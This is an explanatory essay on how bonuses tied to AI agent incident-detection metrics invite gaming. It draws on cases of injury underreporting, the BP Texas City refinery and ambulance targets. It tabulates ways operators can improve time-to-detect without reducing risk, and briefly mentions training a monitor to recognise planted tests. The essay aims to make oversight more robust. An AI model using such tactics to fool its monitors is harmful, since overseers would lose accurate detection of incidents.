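A company that sets detection targets will often want to reward staff for meeting them. Rewards can weaken the link between a metric and the harm it stands for, because people can often improve the figure without making anything safer. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

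Suppose 200 teams run AI agents. Of the 100 teams with an average time-to-detect under 30 minutes, 5% have a serious incident each year, compared with 10% of the 100 slower teams. Their company then offers a bonus for getting under 30 minutes, and 80 of the slower teams qualify by starting the clock later. The company can still expect 15 serious incidents a year, but 13 of them will now be in the under-30-minute group, which has grown to 180 teams and has a rate of 7.2%. The 20 teams still in the slower group have a rate of 10%, which is now only about 40% higher instead of double. A validation study that ended before the bonus began would overstate how well the metric predicts harm afterwards.

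### The bonus scheme at Texas City

Before the 2005 explosion, BP's Texas City refinery had a bonus scheme that covered most of its workforce. Costs determined 50% of the bonus and safety 10%, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the scheme was the recordable injury rate, which the Board says excluded deaths, so the deaths of three workers in 2004 did not count against the bonus. The reported injury rate fell that year, and BP increased the payout.

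Senior managers' individual contracts did count deaths, but health, safety and the environment together typically made up less than 20% of a manager's score, and none of the measures covered process safety.

It is unclear how much of the drop in the injury rate was real. In 2004 the refinery expanded a programme in which staff watched each other work and gave feedback on unsafe behaviour, which may have prevented some falls and cuts. But after the furnace fire that March, BP's own investigators warned that the site's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes".

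Hopkins thinks even a 10% share influenced people, because a bonus is also a form of praise, although no single worker could do much to change a refinery-wide payout. He thinks a safety bonus could only have mattered to the most senior executives' pride and reputation, since they earned far more from company stock.

### Activities and failures

Hopkins supports linking pay to process safety, but in *Thinking about process safety indicators* he warns that any reward gives people a reason "to manage the indicator itself". He considers this a bigger problem for measures of activity than for counts of failures. If a manager's pay depends on how many people complete safety training, the manager can shorten the course and train more of them. If it depends on how many audit recommendations staff have dealt with, the manager can let staff deal with each one less thoroughly. Managers can do this in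 good conscience, since the training took place and staff responded to the audit.

A count of equipment failures is harder to improve this way. Someone would have to leave failures out of the record, which Hopkins says takes "some element of dishonesty".

The distinction is useful but less sharp than it sounds, because someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Hopkins points out that the Baker Panel needed a long definition to count fires. That definition included soot inside a distillation tower but not a fire in an office rubbish bin.

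Time-to-detect depends on when the clock starts and stops. In the example of the wrongly merged customer records, reasonable choices of these points gave times from 10 to 55 minutes for the same event, so an engineer who prefers the 10-minute figure can report it without lying. Basing pay on time-to-detect therefore has much the same weakness as basing it on a measure of activity, even though time-to-detect appears to measure failures.

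### Do people hide injuries when rewards depend on them?

Some people falsify failure counts. Walter Cardin, a safety manager for a contractor at three US nuclear sites, misclassified injuries or lied about how they had happened. The contractor used the resulting injury rates to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses. *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee, says the trial covered over 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments. Some workers testified that they got delayed treatment or were denied proper care because of the fraud.

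The rebuilding of San Francisco's Bay Bridge is a less clear-cut case. The contractor offered financial and other rewards for a safe workplace. It recorded 23 injuries, and its reported injury rate was about a quarter of the average on similar local projects, according to the California State Auditor's *San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety* (2006). EHS Today's *Bay Bridge Contractor Failed to Report Injuries, Cal/OSHA Concludes* (2006) reports that the state's workplace safety agency later concluded the contractor had failed to record, or had recorded inaccurately, as many as 13 injuries. Even if all 13 were missing from the original count, adding them would raise the rate to only about 40% of the average. The site may have been safer than others, or there may have been more injuries that the agency did not find.

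People may also hide injuries when no bonus is at stake. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, used injury targets, league tables and contract terms to push its staff and contractors to improve safety. In 2010 the rail regulator noticed that, for every major injury, such as a broken bone, the company was reporting about one less severe injury that kept someone off work for more than three days. The regulator expected at least two.

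*Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), by the rail safety body RSSB, estimated that 500 to 600 of these lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years, about 40% of the true total in the two divisions it studied. RIDDOR is the British regulation that requires employers to report injuries. The estimate assumes a normal ratio of about three lost-time injuries to each major one. Heinrich's ratios are unreliable in general, but RSSB had better grounds for this one because Network Rail's own ratio rose to 2.7 after the underreporting came to light.

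RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. Some contractors had unwritten policies that discouraged reporting, and some managers offered staff incentives not to report. RSSB found no sign that directors had ordered any of this. Directors believed that better equipment and working practices were bringing the injury rate down. RSSB blamed the pressure and fear that came with targets, league tables and contract terms, along with repeated reorganisations and greater use of temporary workers. It did not think bonuses were a significant cause. Its account of the causes is based mainly on interviews with an unrepresentative sample, but an industry panel that included unions, contractors and the regulator recognised its findings.

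Survey evidence suggests that punishment discourages injury reporting more than rewards do. In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) asked 1,020 apprentices how often people on their current site reported injuries. Among those whose employers disciplined injured workers, or threatened to, 24% answered "always" or "most of the time", compared with 48% of the others. But where employers rewarded individuals for having no injuries, 56% gave one of those answers, compared with 45% elsewhere.

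This doesn't prove that rewards encourage honest reporting. Sites with rewards also tended to have safety coaching, so they may have been better run. The apprentices also gave their impressions of their colleagues' behaviour, not their own, and only 70 worked under threat of discipline.

The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found only two studies of whether safety incentive programmes affect injury reporting, and both concluded there was no relationship. Experts it consulted were still concerned about programmes that reward low injury rates. Overall, the evidence shows that rewards and pressure can lead people to hide injuries, but not how often a typical bonus scheme does so.

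### Improving time-to-detect without reducing risk

This evidence comes from workplace injury counts, not from companies that run AI agents. But an agent operator could make its time-to-detect look better with much less effort than an employer would need to hide a serious injury.

Suppose the invented company records ten incidents in a month. Its monitor flags seven of them after 30 minutes each. In an eighth, the alert comes 30 minutes after the first visible sign, but an investigation shows that the incident had begun a full day before the alert. The other two are misdirected emails, which customers report after 10 hours. The table shows how the company could change its figures without making its agent any safer:

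| Change | Mean time-to-detect | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 285 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Start every clock 20 minutes later | 265 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Add 90 trivial alerts, each raised within 1 minute | 29 minutes | 1 minute |
| Declare email outside the monitor's scope | 206 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Close the eighth case without finding out when it began | 144 minutes | 30 minutes |
| All four | 1.7 minutes | 1 minute |

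None of these changes requires anyone to enter a figure they know to be false. Using the median would protect against two of them, but not against later start times or trivial alerts.

#### Starting the clock later

The company can have someone outside the response team set each start time from the agent's logs, using a written rule such as "the first harmful action". At three hours per incident, this would take 30 hours a month. The company would also need to keep detailed logs for as long as an incident might stay hidden, and it would get its monthly figures later.

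To compare one year with the next, an agent operator would also have to keep the same rule for when the clock starts. English ambulance services once had to reach the most urgent calls within 8 minutes, but for one class of these, "Red 2", staff had an extra 60 seconds to assess the call before the clock started, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The extra time was sensible, but NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2014) explains that the different starting points made it impossible to combine Red 2 with the other class, "Red 1", in a single figure.

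#### Counting trivial alerts

If the company reports each level of severity separately, 90 trivial alerts can't hide a slow response to a serious incident. But staff then have a reason to change the severity labels. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* notes that ambulance staff themselves recorded whether a call was an emergency and could reclassify it, which made gaming possible. A second reviewer who doesn't know the detection times could check the labels, but this takes more staff time.

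#### Narrowing what is monitored

The company should report missed incidents and monitoring coverage next to its detection speed. The two misdirected emails would then count as misses even if the monitor was never meant to read email.

But a team that loses its bonus over missed incidents has a good reason not to look for them. People outside the team therefore have to look, using audits and planted tests in every system the agent can use. This costs money, and better searches will make the figures look worse at first. California's workplace safety agency had no process for checking the accuracy of employers' injury reports. Its acting chief told the State Auditor that the agency had limited resources and higher priorities.

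#### Closing cases too early

The 8-minute ambulance target also stopped the clock too soon. The first vehicle to arrive met the target, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. According to Public Finance, one in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a further, hidden wait for a vehicle that could take them. England has since changed the rule so that the clock stops only when the most appropriate response arrives, as the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* explains.

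An auditor can reopen a random sample of closed AI agent cases and check when each incident began, what it affected and whether it is really over. By the rule of three, a sample of 60 without a mistake would suggest that staff close fewer than 5% of cases wrongly. At two hours per case, the audit would take 120 hours. A small operator could save time by checking mainly cases where the agent had access to money or private data, though it would then learn less about the rest.

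Checking procedures takes less work than reopening cases but provides weaker evidence. For Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013), consultants visited six of Network Rail's contractors and found well-developed reporting arrangements at all of them. That is encouraging, but a supervisor can discourage a report even where the formal arrangements are good.

Another easy check is to compare the incident log with records that the response team does not control, much as the rail regulator compared minor injuries with major ones. If the log shows half as many payment errors as last year but the bank has reversed just as many payments, somebody should find out why.

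### The case for rewards

The simplest way to avoid all this would be to reward no detection metric. The main objection is that people tend to ignore metrics that have no consequences. The count of leaks at BP's Texas City refinery rose for two years, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes it as a metric that BP "tracked but not managed". None of the refinery's main process-safety indicators affected anyone's bonus.

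Until 2003, the bonus formula included the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on target. The refinery's process-safety manager said this share had fallen since it was dropped from the formula. This fits the objection well, but it is one manager's observation, and pressure to cut costs could also explain the fall.

Ambulance services are a better comparison because all the UK countries had the same target, which was to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England made the target part of a public rating system, in which failure damaged a service's reputation. Only England met the target, and the other countries missed it by wide margins. The public ratings evidently changed what English services did, what they recorded, or both.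 The use of motorbikes, which can't carry patients to hospital, suggests that at least some of the effort went into meeting the target rather than getting patients there.

Hopkins concludes that companies should link pay to process safety but choose the measures carefully. Maslen and Hopkins, in *Do incentives work?*, note that incentive schemes have historically left out major-accident risk. Hopkins prefers goals that each manager can influence, and he doesn't think they need to be numerical. For example, a personnel manager could be responsible for keeping safety-critical jobs filled, and a superior would judge how well the manager did it.

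Hopkins and Maslen also discuss delaying bonuses for several years, an idea from the finance industry. With AI agents, the delay could allow an incident that stays hidden for months to come to light before the company pays anyone for fast detection. But serious incidents are rare, so most managers would collect the delayed bonus whether or not they had controlled the risk.

The share of planted tests that the monitor catches is probably the best metric for the invented company to reward, as long as outsiders design the tests and false alarms count against the score. Cheating would still be possible, for example by training the monitor to recognise the tests, but it would take more effort than changing a start time. The company could leave time-to-detect out of its bonuses and still require managers to explain why it got worse. Hopkins similarly recommends finding out the reason for poor results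 on activity measures before penalising anyone. Detection may have slowed because the team has too few people to answer the alerts.
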